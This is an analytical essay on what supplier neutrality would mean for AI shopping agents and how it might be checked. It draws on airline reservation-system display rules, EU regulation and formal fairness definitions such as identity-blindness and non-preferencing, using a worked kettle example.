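# Specifying and verifying neutrality between suppliers for AI agents that mediate markets

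## Where an AI agent chooses between suppliers

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for goods or services, compares them, and recommends or buys one on a person's behalf. The company that runs the agent is its operator. The shops, hotels and other businesses the agent may choose from are suppliers, and an offer is one product or service from one supplier at stated terms. The person sees only a few of the offers, sometimes only the winner, so the agent largely determines which supplier makes the sale. The operator may own one of the competing suppliers or take money from some of them. This raises the questions of what neutrality, or treating suppliers evenly, would mean for an agent and whether anyone outside the operator could check it.

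Agents differ in how much of the purchase they handle. The most limited agents only advise. The buyer describes what they want, the agent searches the web, suggests a few products and links to a shop, and the buyer pays there. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, calls this "conversational commerce" in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), and found that this was the only kind available to French users at that date. It illustrates a fully delegated purchase with a present for a relative. After the user's first request, the agent chooses the gift based on what it knows about the user, finds the merchant with the best price and suitable delivery, and pays without further input.

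Meta released Muse, a personal agent that handles shopping, email and bookings, in the United States in September 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that by October more than 10 million people there and in Canada had set it up, and that Mark Zuckerberg has called shopping its top use. Muse is a general agent, meaning it can move between stores. Other agents, such as Amazon's Rufus, work inside a single store. Both kinds choose between suppliers, since Amazon's store carries independent sellers alongside Amazon's own goods, but only a general agent can move a sale from one store to another.

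The market is concentrated and, for shopping, still small. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited by the Autorité de la concurrence, estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. The authority counts ordinary chat assistants as agents, so the figure describes general use and is weak evidence about purchases. Agents supplied less than 5% of the traffic to French shopping sites. The authority thinks this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030, according to the press release for its opinion, *AI agents*. A 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast has agents handling 10% to 20% of US online spending by the same year. Traffic is probably a worse measure than spending of agents' influence on sales, because a buyer who completes a purchase inside the agent may never visit the shop's site.

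### Who earns from the choice

The winning supplier earns its margin on the sale, but only some business models give the agent's operator a stake in which supplier wins. Subscriptions, which cost individuals up to about $100 a month, and charges for computing use bring in the same money whichever supplier the agent picks.

A fee on sales, even a uniform one, gives an AI agent's operator a reason to prefer suppliers who pay it over suppliers who don't, and a percentage fee also gives it a reason to prefer more expensive goods. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI took a fee from merchants for Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button that it added to ChatGPT in September 2025. The company told Fortune (2025) that product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the fee did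 not affect them, but buyers had to trust that this was true. Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in January 2026, gives an operator another financial reason to favor some suppliers.

An operator has the most at stake when it owns one of the suppliers. It keeps the whole retail margin when the agent picks its own shop, but earns at most a fee when the agent picks a rival. A tie of ownership or payment between a supplier and the operator is called an affiliation, and an operator engages in self-preferencing when it treats its own offers better than similar offers from others. The Autorité de la concurrence lists self-preferencing among the risks that could emerge as agents become gateways to other services, along with the influence of partnerships and advertising on answers. It had not found that any operator did these things.

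### Three offers for a kettle

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a kettle, and the agent finds three offers (the numbers are invented):

- Offer A costs £30 and comes from the operator's own shop. 95% of buyers keep it.
- Offer B is the same kettle at £30, with the same delivery, from an independent shop. 93% keep it.
- Offer C is a different kettle at £27 from a small seller. 90% keep it.

The keep rate roughly measures how well the choice suited the buyer. Out of 1,000 buyers, 50 send back A, 70 send back B and 100 send back C.

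A and B sell the same kettle at the same price with the same delivery, yet 20 more buyers in every thousand return it when it comes from B. The operator's shop, A, may pack its goods better, or buyers may trust its familiar name and overlook a small scratch. The independent shop, B, may make returns easier, in which case its lower keep rate reflects better service. The agent may also have partly caused the gap by describing A more warmly. Much of the disagreement about neutrality is over whether the agent may use this difference of two percentage points, and who has to show what causes it.

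A buyer who chooses C over A saves £3 but accepts an extra one-in-twenty chance of having to send the kettle back. Some buyers would make that trade and others wouldn't. An agent that puts A first might therefore be serving a cautious buyer or its operator, and one purchase isn't enough to tell which.

### From reach to checkout

A supplier can lose the sale before, during or after ranking, which is the obvious place to look for favouritism. Before ranking, the agent has to reach suppliers, search among them, decide which offers to keep and perhaps ask the buyer a question. The checkout follows ranking.

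Amazon is the clearest case of a supplier that an agent can't reach. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, then blocked the assistant from shopping in its store in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon was also pressing a court case against Perplexity, another AI company, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Part of the reason is financial, because Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and an agent that reads the store for the buyer could bypass the adverts. Herrera's sources say Amazon also worries about the quality of the search results Muse would show and about its own hold on customers.

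In late November the two companies were in talks, mainly over search results and advertising. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Shopify, whose software runs the online stores of many independent merchants, had welcomed Muse from the start, as Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*.

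Muse cannot choose a kettle sold only on Amazon while Amazon blocks it, however evenly it ranks the kettles it finds. The block excludes a large part of the market, since Amazon's site took the final order in 59.7% of US shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A promise of neutrality can therefore cover only the suppliers an agent can reach. Amazon shut itself out, so it would be odd to blame Meta for favouritism. But if Amazon lets Muse in on terms about adverts or the order of results, those terms could amount to an affiliation, and any test of Muse's neutrality would have to take account of them.

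Other retailers give agents some access. According to PYMNTS, QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout.

For small sellers, the obstacle is more often technical. Sellers built their pages for people, and an agent often finds no structured data, reviews or photographs that it can use. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. The estimate comes from Mirakl, a software company that sells a remedy for the problem, and the true share may well be higher.

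Two commerce protocols, which are shared technical standards for how agents and shops deal with each other, are meant to fix this. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Without a standard, fifty assistants and fifty retailers need 2,500 separate connections, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining UCP*. Under UCP, each shop publishes one machine-readable file on its website listing its services, supported functions (catalogue search, basket, checkout) and payment methods. The agent sends its own profile with each request, and the shop's system uses only the functions that both sides support, in the newest version they share. The agent can then open a checkout session, add an item and get back a total, while the shop remains the legal seller. In Google's demonstration, a $35 bouquet with a 10% discount code comes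 to $31.50.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Merchants apply for admission, send their catalogue in regular data feeds, and build the connections through which the agent orders and pays.

UCP looks more even-handed because any shop can publish a file without asking permission, but agents won't necessarily show every shop they can read. As of October, Google had to select US merchants before they could have it pass a basket to their own site or take payment inside its interface, and merchants in Canada and Australia faced a wait until 2027 for the tool that manages this, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*. A common standard also doesn't oblige anyone to connect. Amazon and Meta both joined UCP's technical council in April 2026, five months before Amazon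 blocked Muse.

Once an agent can reach suppliers, it has to search for products, and it often runs only a few queries. PPC Land reported that in the French authority's own trial, ChatGPT typically ran four web queries per answer and Gemini ran an average of 2.8 when looking for products. A seller whose pages do badly on those queries never enters the comparison. The agent may also draw on another company's search engine, a partner's data or its operator's own index of the web, and any bias in that source carries over into the agent's choices.

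The offers an agent considers after searching and filtering are the candidate set. A rule such as "drop any seller with fewer than 100 reviews" would remove C even though it doesn't refer to ownership. Filtering by delivery method can have the same effect if only the operator's shop uses a particular warehouse. A feature that reveals who the supplier is in this way is a proxy. Some systems choose between shops selling the same product, such as A and B with their kettle, in a separate step. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT first chose products and then picked among the merchants selling each one, using factors that included availability and price. A and B both charge £30, so if both have the kettle in stock, they tie on those two factors and the sale depends on whatever breaks the tie.

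The agent may ask the buyer a question, and its choice of question can steer the result. Asking "Would you like to spend less?" helps C, while asking "Do you want to avoid the bother of a return?" helps A. Both questions are reasonable, so the steering is hard to spot in a single conversation.

The agent then ranks and describes the suppliers. A page of search results also shows lower-ranked suppliers, so B can still make a sale from third place. An agent may name only one or two, and the Autorité de la concurrence treats the small number of offers in an answer as a competition risk in itself. Description matters even when the ranking is fair. If the agent presents A as coming "from a trusted retailer" and B as coming "from an online shop", most buyers will take that as a recommendation of A.

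Checkout is the last point at which a supplier can lose a sale. When A has a button that completes the purchase and B has a link to an unfamiliar site with a form to fill in, some buyers will choose A for convenience. How much this step matters depends on the operator's plans. OpenAI shifted from Instant Checkout towards product discovery in March 2026, citing weak user engagement among its reasons, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI pivots ChatGPT away from e-commerce*. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, and from then on the shopper is dealing with an agent operated by the seller.

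Small disadvantages compound along this path. If an offer has an independent 90% chance of getting through each of six stages, it gets through all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An outsider who tests only the ranking, by giving the agent a ready-made list of offers, would miss most of that loss.

### What an agent might be neutral about

An agent can be even-handed in one respect and badly skewed in another. Five kinds of favouritism are worth keeping apart:

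| What tilts the choice | How it might look with the kettles |
|---|---|
| Ownership by the operator | A beats B because the operator owns A's shop |
| Payment | B beats C because B's shop pays a fee on each sale |
| Brand fame | A beats C because the model met A's name far more often in training |
| Position in a list | B beats A because B stood first on the page the agent read |
| Wording of the listing | C beats B because C's seller wrote "award-winning" |

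Ownership and payment, the two forms of affiliation, give the operator a motive. The other three can arise without anyone at the company wanting them. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) audited GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek and found that each had stable favourites across a range of topics, largely regardless of who was asking or how they phrased the question. For laptops, the rank correlations between sets of recommendations stayed above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents preferred some sources even among items that met the same requirements, and sometimes chose a less satisfying item. Supplying the missing information and prompting the agent to reconsider its assumptions about a source reduced the effect, which suggests that some of this favouritism comes from agents guessing when data is missing.

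The kinds also overlap. If the operator's shop is a household name, the agent could prefer A because the operator owns it or because it is famous, and the independent shop loses the sale either way. A regulator would care about the difference, because the first is a business practice and the second is a flaw in a model, and they probably need different remedies.

It is also unclear whether an agent should be neutral about all five factors. Fame carries some information about reliability. So does wording, when the listing gives the kettle's capacity and guarantee rather than just praise. An offer's position is informative if the shop has sorted its page by customer ratings, though it can otherwise look like pure noise. Researchers call the tendency to choose an offer because of its position "position bias". Payment is the weakest reason to favour an offer, though a seller confident of its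 product may be more willing to pay for a sale. Ownership is the hardest case, because the operator's ownership of the shop may be the reason buyers keep A slightly more often than B.

Five views of neutrality differ on these questions. The first is that the agent should ignore who the supplier is, so swapping the shops' names on A and B would not change its choice. The second is that the supplier's identity may count, but only for its value to the buyer, so the agent may rank A above B because of A's two-point lead in satisfied buyers, but never because of the operator's margin. The third is that suppliers should get a fair share of exposure, meaning attention or the chance of selection, so B, which is almost as good as A, should win almost as often over many purchases. The fourth is that the agent should put loyalty to the buyer first and owes the three shops nothing, so it should simply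 work out whether this buyer would rather save £3 with C. The fifth and most sceptical is that no ranking is neutral, so the operator should disclose that it owns A's shop and leave any remaining problems to competition from other agents.

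## The view that the agent should ignore who the supplier is

The simplest view of neutrality is identity-blindness, the requirement that changing only the supplier's identity must not change the agent's choice. An AI agent can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so the exact version is about probabilities. Let q be the buyer's request, x the features of the offers apart from who supplies them (price, delivery time, specification and so on), and s the list of suppliers attached to the offers. An agent is identity-blind if, for every q, every x, every offer i and any two lists of suppliers s and s′,

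P(agent chooses i | q, x, s) = P(agent chooses i | q, x, s′)

If the agent picks the first of two kettles 70% of the time, it must still pick the first 70% of the time after the two shops selling them swap names.

In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt borrows the term "unawareness" from research on fair algorithms to name a rule under which a ranking ignores whether the platform itself is the seller. This rule is narrower than identity-blindness, which also forbids favouring a famous shop that has no tie to the operator.

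The arguments for ignoring the supplier's identity are mostly practical. Nobody has to judge which supplier is better, which regulators are poorly placed to do and operators have a financial reason to get wrong. Outsiders can test whether an agent follows the rule by swapping the supplier names on two offers and repeating the request. The test takes some care to do well, but it doesn't require the agent's code or the operator's sales records. Nor does it require proof of a motive, because the swap reveals a preference for one supplier whether it comes from ownership, a fee or the model's training.

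In the kettle example, A and B differ only in which shop sells them, so an identity-blind agent has no reason to prefer either. It can't use the two-point gap in keep rates, because that is a fact about the shops and using it requires knowing which shop is which. The agent may weigh C's £3 saving and the specification of its kettle, but it must ignore that C comes from a small seller.

A and B therefore tie, and the definition doesn't determine which of them gets the sale. An agent that always takes the first offer on its list is identity-blind, but whoever controls the order of the list controls the sale. Alphabetical order depends on the name, so it breaks the rule. A coin toss is probably the safest tie-break. Over 1,000 buyers it gives each shop 500 sales, and buyers return 60 kettles, 25 to A and 35 to B. If the agent had sent everyone to A, they would have returned 50. Ignoring the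 names therefore leads to ten extra returns per thousand buyers, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator would do if it could look at the names.

### Flights on a travel agent's screen

This view had its longest trial in air travel. Travel agents looked up flights in computer reservation systems, which listed many airlines' schedules, fares and free seats, and nearly all of these systems were owned by airlines. In the 1980s, United's and American's systems together handled 70% of the domestic revenue that US travel agents booked, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Travellers relied on a ranking they never saw, much as buyers rely on the ranking an AI agent makes. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) explains that a screen held about seven lines and that the first flight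 got the most bookings, partly because it was often the best and partly because it was listed first.

The owners took advantage of this. Before 1984, a system often listed its owner's flights above rival flights that suited the traveller better, and it left out some attractive rival services and fares, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, responded with rules that GAO testimony dates to November 1984. The rules barred a system from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights in its main display. They also required each system to search a minimum number of connecting airports, because leaving a rival's hub out of the search would hide the rival's connections there.

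Ranking by name was now illegal, so several system owners looked for neutral-sounding criteria that favoured them. One was the "on-line preference", which placed connections on a single airline above connections between two airlines. Travellers usually do prefer to stay with one airline, but the rule also favoured large airlines with hubs, which owned the systems. Frontier, a small airline flying jets into Denver, lost out to a commuter airline flying turboprops on the same routes. The commuter airline sold its flights under United's code, so United's Apollo system counted a change from one of them to a United flight at Denver as a single-airline connection, while it counted the same change from a Frontier flight as a connection between two airlines. Reno Air complained of an Apollo display for Newark to Reno that listed 17 single-airline connections above one shared by American and Reno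 Air, although the shared connection arrived before all 17 and more than four hours before nine of them.

Apollo also relied heavily on "displacement time", the gap between the departure time the traveller asked for and the time the flight left. This helped airlines with many connecting flights through a hub, because one of those flights usually left near the requested time. Alaska Airlines had a one-stop flight from Seattle to Burbank that Apollo could list well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated that the display could cost it $15 million a year in revenue, and Midwest Express put its loss at several million. Both figures come from the complaining airlines, and the Department of Transportation relied on them only with the caveat "if accurate".

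A name swap would have revealed the on-line preference but not the use of displacement time. If Frontier's jets had carried United's code, their connections would have moved up the list, so the on-line preference did depend on identity, even though the 1984 rules allowed it. Displacement time did not depend on identity. If an auditor had exchanged the names of Alaska and United on every flight to Burbank, Apollo would have produced the same order, with the slower connections still on top. Failing to detect such a practice is a serious weakness in a definition whose main attraction is that outsiders can test it.

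The two rulemakings also describe several smaller ways round the ban:

| Method | How it worked | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary displays | The 1984 ban covered only a system's main display, so some systems offered biased extra ones | Obtained agreements to stop, then banned them in 1992 |
| Too few connecting airports | Some systems limited the airports that rival airlines could nominate | Banned the limits in 1992 |
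| Repeated listings | Partner airlines listed one flight under each of their codes, which filled more of the screen | Europe allowed two codes; the US set no limit |
| Unrealistic schedules | Airlines misstated flight times when systems ranked non-stop flights by duration | Systems agreed to stop ranking them that way |
| Biasing software | American gave some travel agencies a program that could show only American's flights | The US proposed a ban and dropped it in 2004 |

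Airlines without their own system could also manipulate the ranking, as the misstated schedules show. An AI agent that ranks by promised delivery date would give sellers the same incentive to misstate that date.

In 1997, more than three years after Alaska complained, the Department required each system to offer at least one display without the on-line preference. Any display also had to either make significant use of total journey time in selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. The Department had already banned the use of names, but it now had to decide how much travel time mattered to passengers. It also considered a broader rule that display criteria must be "rationally related to consumer preferences", but postponed it after several airlines and systems objected that it was too vague. That rule would have brought back the judgement of merit that identity-blindness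 was supposed to make unnecessary.

By 2004 all the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the motive for bias was now payment rather than ownership. Travellers were also booking more flights on airlines' own websites. The Department of Transportation let the display rules end on 31 July that year. It found that the companies running the systems "clearly wish to be able to sell bias" and would probably do so without a rule, but it expected other sources of information to limit the harm over time. The Department's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) later prohibited undisclosed bias in the flight search results of airlines and ticket agents. This is a weaker requirement, because a seller can comply by disclosing the bias.

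### The European code and its audits

The European Union has kept its display rules much longer. It adopted a code of conduct in 1989 and replaced it with *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009), which forbids ranking on any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". The word "indirectly" makes this ban broader than the American one, and the code also gives a system little choice of criteria. The travel agent can have journeys ranked by fare, including all unavoidable taxes and charges. Otherwise, non-stop journeys come first, in order of departure time, and all other journeys follow in order of total travel time, so Apollo could not have ranked connections by displacement time under these rules.

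The code required each system to submit an independently audited report on its ownership and governance every four years and whenever the European Commission asked, but it didn't require an audit of the rankings. The report would show whether an airline owned the system and so had a motive for bias, but not whether flights appeared in the right order. The Commission could demand other audits during an investigation. The code names four articles as likely subjects of those audits, and the article on displays isn't one of them.

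An amendment that took effect in May 2024 ended the duty to report every four years and kept only the Commission's power to ask for a report. The reason given in the amendment's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Rapporteringskrav innen veitransport og luftfart* (2024), is that airlines no longer own reservation systems and show no sign of wanting to buy them back.

The rest of the code was still in force in May 2026, when the European Commission proposed to replace it. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on multimodal booking* (2026) would repeal the code but keep its central ban, and extend that ban from travel agents' systems to consumer booking sites and other forms of transport. Ranking criteria could not relate to the operator's identity, directly or indirectly, unless the user explicitly asked for that. Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law.

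The new ranking rules would be looser. A site could choose its default order from a list of criteria that includes final price, travel time and greenhouse gas emissions, and users could combine the criteria. Airlines could pay for prominence, but the site would have to label paid prominence and could apply it only when the user asked. The proposal would end the remaining ownership audits and would not replace them with audits of rankings. An AI agent that compares fares from two or more airlines and links to their sites appears to fit the proposal's definition of a covered service, though the proposal exempts general search engines and small and medium-sized companies.

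The Commission's 2020 evaluation of the code found that a neutral display still mattered because travel agents relied heavily on the systems, especially for business travel. It also found that the code had not put airlines of different sizes on an equal footing, since small airlines still had less bargaining power over their contracts with the systems. A ranking rule was always unlikely to change that bargaining power. The history is decent evidence that a ban on using names is workable and that owners will look for substitutes, but much weaker evidence of how far the ban helped travellers. Even for its 1997 rules, the Department said it lacked the information to quantify the benefits.

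### When other features give the name away

Displacement time worked for United because it was a proxy. Online shops offer many more proxies. Haupt lists delivery method, return policy and seller ratings as features that can correlate with a platform's own offers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent searches 100 offers, 20 of them from the operator's shop. The operator's warehouse delivers 18 of those 20 and only 4 of the other 80. The correlation between warehouse delivery and ownership is then about 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent that never reads a shop's name but prefers warehouse delivery will favour nearly all of the operator's offers and hardly any of its rivals'. It will also pass a name swap, because swapping the names doesn't change how each offer is delivered.

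Haupt proposes screening the features. The operator measures how strongly each one is associated with ownership, using either correlation or mutual information (how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the owner). It publishes a threshold in advance, and a feature above the threshold can't enter the ranking directly. This would stop the warehouse trick, but it could also exclude information buyers care about, since the warehouse may really be faster. There is also no obviously right threshold. Screening features one at a time can also miss combinations that identify a supplier. A 45-day return period, a particular courier and prices ending in 95p may each be common across the market while only one shop has all three.

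Defenders of identity-blindness can point to the European code, which deals with proxies by permitting only a few criteria. If an agent may use only price and delivery date, it has little information that could stand in for the supplier's identity. This is a good reply for flights, where fare, departure time and journey time cover most of what travellers want to know. It is less convincing for kettles, because a short list would leave out noise, build quality and the guarantee, and a list long enough to include them would also bring back proxies for identity.

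### What a name is worth to the buyer

A second objection is that a supplier's identity can be useful to the buyer. According to Haupt, economists who study platforms mostly reject unawareness for this reason. Two offers can match on every recorded feature and still differ in ways that matter to buyers, such as how reliably the seller delivers. Haupt keeps neutrality but lets the agent use a supplier's identity to predict how buyers will respond.

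Fraud makes the problem worse. A dishonest seller could copy B's listing word for word, including the price and the promised delivery date, and never ship anything. The two offers would differ only in the seller's name, so an agent that ignores identity would have to treat them as a tie. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would send half the buyers to the fraud, whereas a sensible person would look up the seller first.

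The airline rules mostly avoided this difficulty because they applied to the ranking and left a person to make the choice. The European code requires a system to mark flights by airlines that the EU has banned from operating. A travel agent could see the mark, or recognise a bad airline, and book something else. When an AI agent completes the purchase itself, no person can apply that knowledge before the booking is made.

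One reply is to use identity only as an entry check. The agent could verify that every seller is a registered business with a working returns address, drop those that fail and then rank the rest blind. This would remove the crudest frauds. But the operator would write the entry conditions, and a demanding one could exclude honest newcomers, as the rule about 100 reviews would exclude C. Defenders could also turn reputation into ordinary features that any shop could earn, such as an independently checked rate of late deliveries. But a detailed record identifies a shop almost as surely as its name does. If the agent may use the keep rates of 95% and 93%, A wins every time, and the agent is no longer ignoring who the supplier is.

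A stronger reply is that operators may use discretion to favour their own shops. Suppose an operator with permission to use names always picks its own shop. With the keep rates in the example, buyers return 50 kettles per thousand, compared with 60 under a coin toss. If B were the better shop and the two rates were reversed, they would return 70, and the coin toss would still give 60. So the coin toss protects buyers whenever the operator's shop is the worse one, which buyers can't easily find out for themselves. There is a precedent in the airline industry, where the Department of Transportation found in 1997 that reservation systems tended to choose display criteria that benefited their owners, even while competing for travel agencies. A blind rule that ignores some useful information may therefore be better than a well-informed ranking by someone with a stake in the result. The loss from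 ignoring that information will vary a lot between markets, and for medicines or second-hand cars it could be far greater than ten extra returns per thousand.

### Names that a model can guess

The older reservation systems worked from tables, so an engineer could stop one from using an airline's name by leaving that column out of the ranking formula. A language model has no such column, and it was trained on product pages, reviews and adverts in which brand names appear next to model numbers, slogans and distinctive features. If someone deletes the manufacturer's name from C's listing but leaves the model number, the language model may still recognise the maker, and a preference for that maker can still affect its choice. A shop's own wording can also identify it, such as the name of its loyalty scheme or the way it describes its returns policy.

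This matters most when the supplier and the brand are the same company, as when the operator's shop sells its own make of kettle. A and B have the same manufacturer, so only clues about the shop could bias the choice between them. The brand audit described earlier found stable favourites in every model it tested, so such clues could trigger an existing preference. The audit doesn't show how often a model identifies a supplier whose name has been removed, or how much doing so changes the model's choice.

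Descriptions that reveal the supplier also complicate the test. If an auditor swaps the names on two listings but leaves the descriptions alone, the agent may see one shop's name with another shop's slogan, and it could respond to the name, the slogan or the mismatch. If the auditor swaps the descriptions too, more than the supplier's identity has changed, so a different choice no longer proves that the agent broke the rule.

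Defenders can answer by splitting the work between a language model and a simple program. The model reads each listing and fills in a fixed form with the price, capacity, guarantee and delivery date, and the program ranks the listings using only the forms. The program isn't trained on adverts, so it hasn't learned to favour any brand. The language model might still favour a shop it recognises when a listing is vague, for instance by recording "usually ships within two days" as two days for A and leaving the box empty for B, but an auditor can find such errors by comparing the forms with the original listings. A harder problem is that a form can't hold everything a buyer might ask for. Someone who wants a kettle that "looks nice in an old kitchen" needs the agent to read the description and look at the photographs.

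## The view that a supplier's identity may count only through its value to the buyer

An identity-blind agent can't consider that one shop packs its kettles better than another. Haupt's alternative, non-preferencing, lets affiliation affect an offer's ranking, but only through a calibrated prediction of how the buyer will respond.

### The variables

Haupt uses six quantities. Two of them, *A* and *C*, share letters with the kettles, so the italic letters here refer to the quantities, and the kettles are always called "offer A", "offer B" and "offer C".

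| Variable | Meaning | Value for offer A |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Affiliation: 1 if the supplier has a tie to the operator, 0 if not | 1 |
| *X* | Features such as price, delivery and reviews | £30, and so on |
| *R* | Ranking: the place the agent gives the offer | First, say |
| *Y* | Outcome: what the buyer does | The buyer keeps the kettle |
| *Y′* | Predicted outcome, with one prediction for each place the offer could take | 95% if first |
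| *C* | Competing offers: the features and affiliations of the rivals | Offers B and C |

In a causal diagram, each quantity is a point, and an arrow from *A* to *R* means that changing the affiliation and nothing else would change the offer's place in the ranking. Affiliation can affect the ranking by two routes. The direct route, *A* → *R*, is favouritism. The indirect route is *A* → *Y′* → *R*, where affiliation changes how buyers are likely to respond and the ranking uses a prediction of that response. Identity-blindness rules out both routes and non-preferencing only the direct one. Under non-preferencing, warehouse delivery can count through the prediction if buyers respond to it, although a proxy screen might bar it from the ranking formula.

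### The three conditions

Calibration means that the prediction must be right on average, for every offer i and every place r:

E[Y′ᵢᵣ | Xᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ] = E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, do(Rᵢ = r)]

E stands for the average and the bar for "given". do(Rᵢ = r) means that someone puts the offer in place r, as in an experiment, rather than just observing offers the agent already puts there. Agents tend to put appealing offers first, so ordinary sales records don't separate an offer's appeal from the effect of its place.

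This condition prevents an operator from inflating the predictions for its own shop. It is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires 95% forecasts to come true 95% of the time overall. Suppose buyers keep 93% of the operator's own kettles and 97% of its rivals', and the two groups sell equally well. The operator could predict 95% for every kettle and still meet the ordinary standard. Those predictions would fail Haupt's version, which has to hold separately for affiliated and independent offers.

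The placement condition is about what the agent does with the prediction:

Aᵢ ⊥⊥ Rᵢ | Y′ᵢ, Cᵢ

The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of". Among offers with the same predictions and the same rivals, knowing which are affiliated must not help to guess where the agent puts them. An operator therefore can't use its margin or a commission to break a tie. It also can't demote its own offers to please a regulator, because the condition is symmetric. Haupt notes that a lawmaker who only wants to stop self-preferencing could replace the condition with an inequality.

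The information condition is meant to ensure that the prediction is an honest forecast with nothing extra hidden in it:

Yᵢ ⊥⊥ Y′ᵢ | Aᵢ, R, Cᵢ

The condition requires that the prediction add no information about what the buyer will do once the affiliation, the ranking and the rivals are known. As printed, it leaves out the offer's own features, Xᵢ, so almost any useful prediction would violate it. If the same kettle costs £30 in one case and £60 in another, a good prediction is higher at £30, where buyers do buy more, so the prediction is informative. The condition fails even in Haupt's own worked example. Adding Xᵢ after the conditioning bar solves the problem. The prediction then cannot draw on useful facts that are missing from the record, so an agent that knows a lot about the buyer would have to log what it used.

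The placement condition doesn't require the agent to put better offers first. An agent that ranked kettles from lowest predicted sales to highest would pass, as long as it did so whoever owned the shops. A rule that ignores affiliation can also fail the condition. Suppose the operator's name reassures buyers, so its kettle at £33 has the same predicted sales as a rival's at £30. An agent that breaks such ties by price will keep choosing the rival's, and affiliation will then predict placement even though the agent never used it. Haupt allows some features to enter the ranking directly, so those features need to go after the conditioning bar too.

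### A worked prediction

Haupt illustrates the definition with a logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. Each offer has a score:

vᵢ = β·Xᵢ + α·Aᵢ + ρ(Rᵢ)

Here β·Xᵢ is the value of the features, α is whatever affiliation adds in buyers' eyes, and ρ(Rᵢ) is the boost from the offer's place. Buying nothing scores zero. The chance that the buyer picks offer i is exp(vᵢ) divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(vⱼ) over all the offers. To predict sales in place r, the agent swaps in the boost for that place:

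Y′ᵢᵣ = exp(β·Xᵢ + α·Aᵢ + ρ(r)) / [1 + exp(β·Xᵢ + α·Aᵢ + ρ(r)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(vⱼ)]

The formula in Haupt's paper differs from this one because of an indexing error. Its denominator repeats offer i's own features where the rivals' belong, and it omits the offer's own term. For two offers that each score 1, the printed version gives each a 73% chance of selling, which adds up to more than 100%. The corrected version gives 42% each. The error doesn't affect the definition.

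Now suppose that the features of offers A and B are each worth 1, the operator's name adds 0.2 to offer A, and first place adds 0.5. When the agent lists offer A first, 60% of buyers choose it and 30% choose offer B. If the operator always used this order, its own shop would outsell the rival two to one. When the agent lists offer B first, 51% choose it and 38% choose offer A. The fair comparison is between each shop's share when it is listed first, 60% against 51%. The operator's name therefore adds about nine points. The other 21 come from the order of the list, and calibration is meant to keep them from counting as merit.

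### Where the idea comes from

The definition adapts research on discrimination against people. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To check this, an analyst infers the hidden causes of the person's record, changes the group while keeping those causes fixed, and recomputes everything that depends on the group.

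One of their examples shows how ignoring the group can backfire. Aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. If it uses both race and colour, it can, in a simple linear model, work out how much of the preference for red reflects aggression and charge only for that.

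Identity-blindness can also favour an operator that runs a shop. Suppose the operator's shop reminds every buyer to leave a review, which brings in 50 extra reviews per product whatever the quality. Offer A, from the operator's shop, has 150 reviews, and offer B, from another shop, has 120. An identity-blind agent that ranks by number of reviews picks offer A, but an agent that knows who runs each shop can subtract the 50 extra reviews and pick offer B.

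Strict counterfactual fairness would go further than Haupt does. If the operator's ownership leads to better packing, and so to a higher keep rate, the agent couldn't use the keep rate at all, because the rate would have been different under another owner. Kusner and colleagues also describe a looser version that accepts some causal paths as fair. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply for more competitive courses. Someone who accepts the choice of course as a fair explanation will object only to any remaining direct effect of gender.

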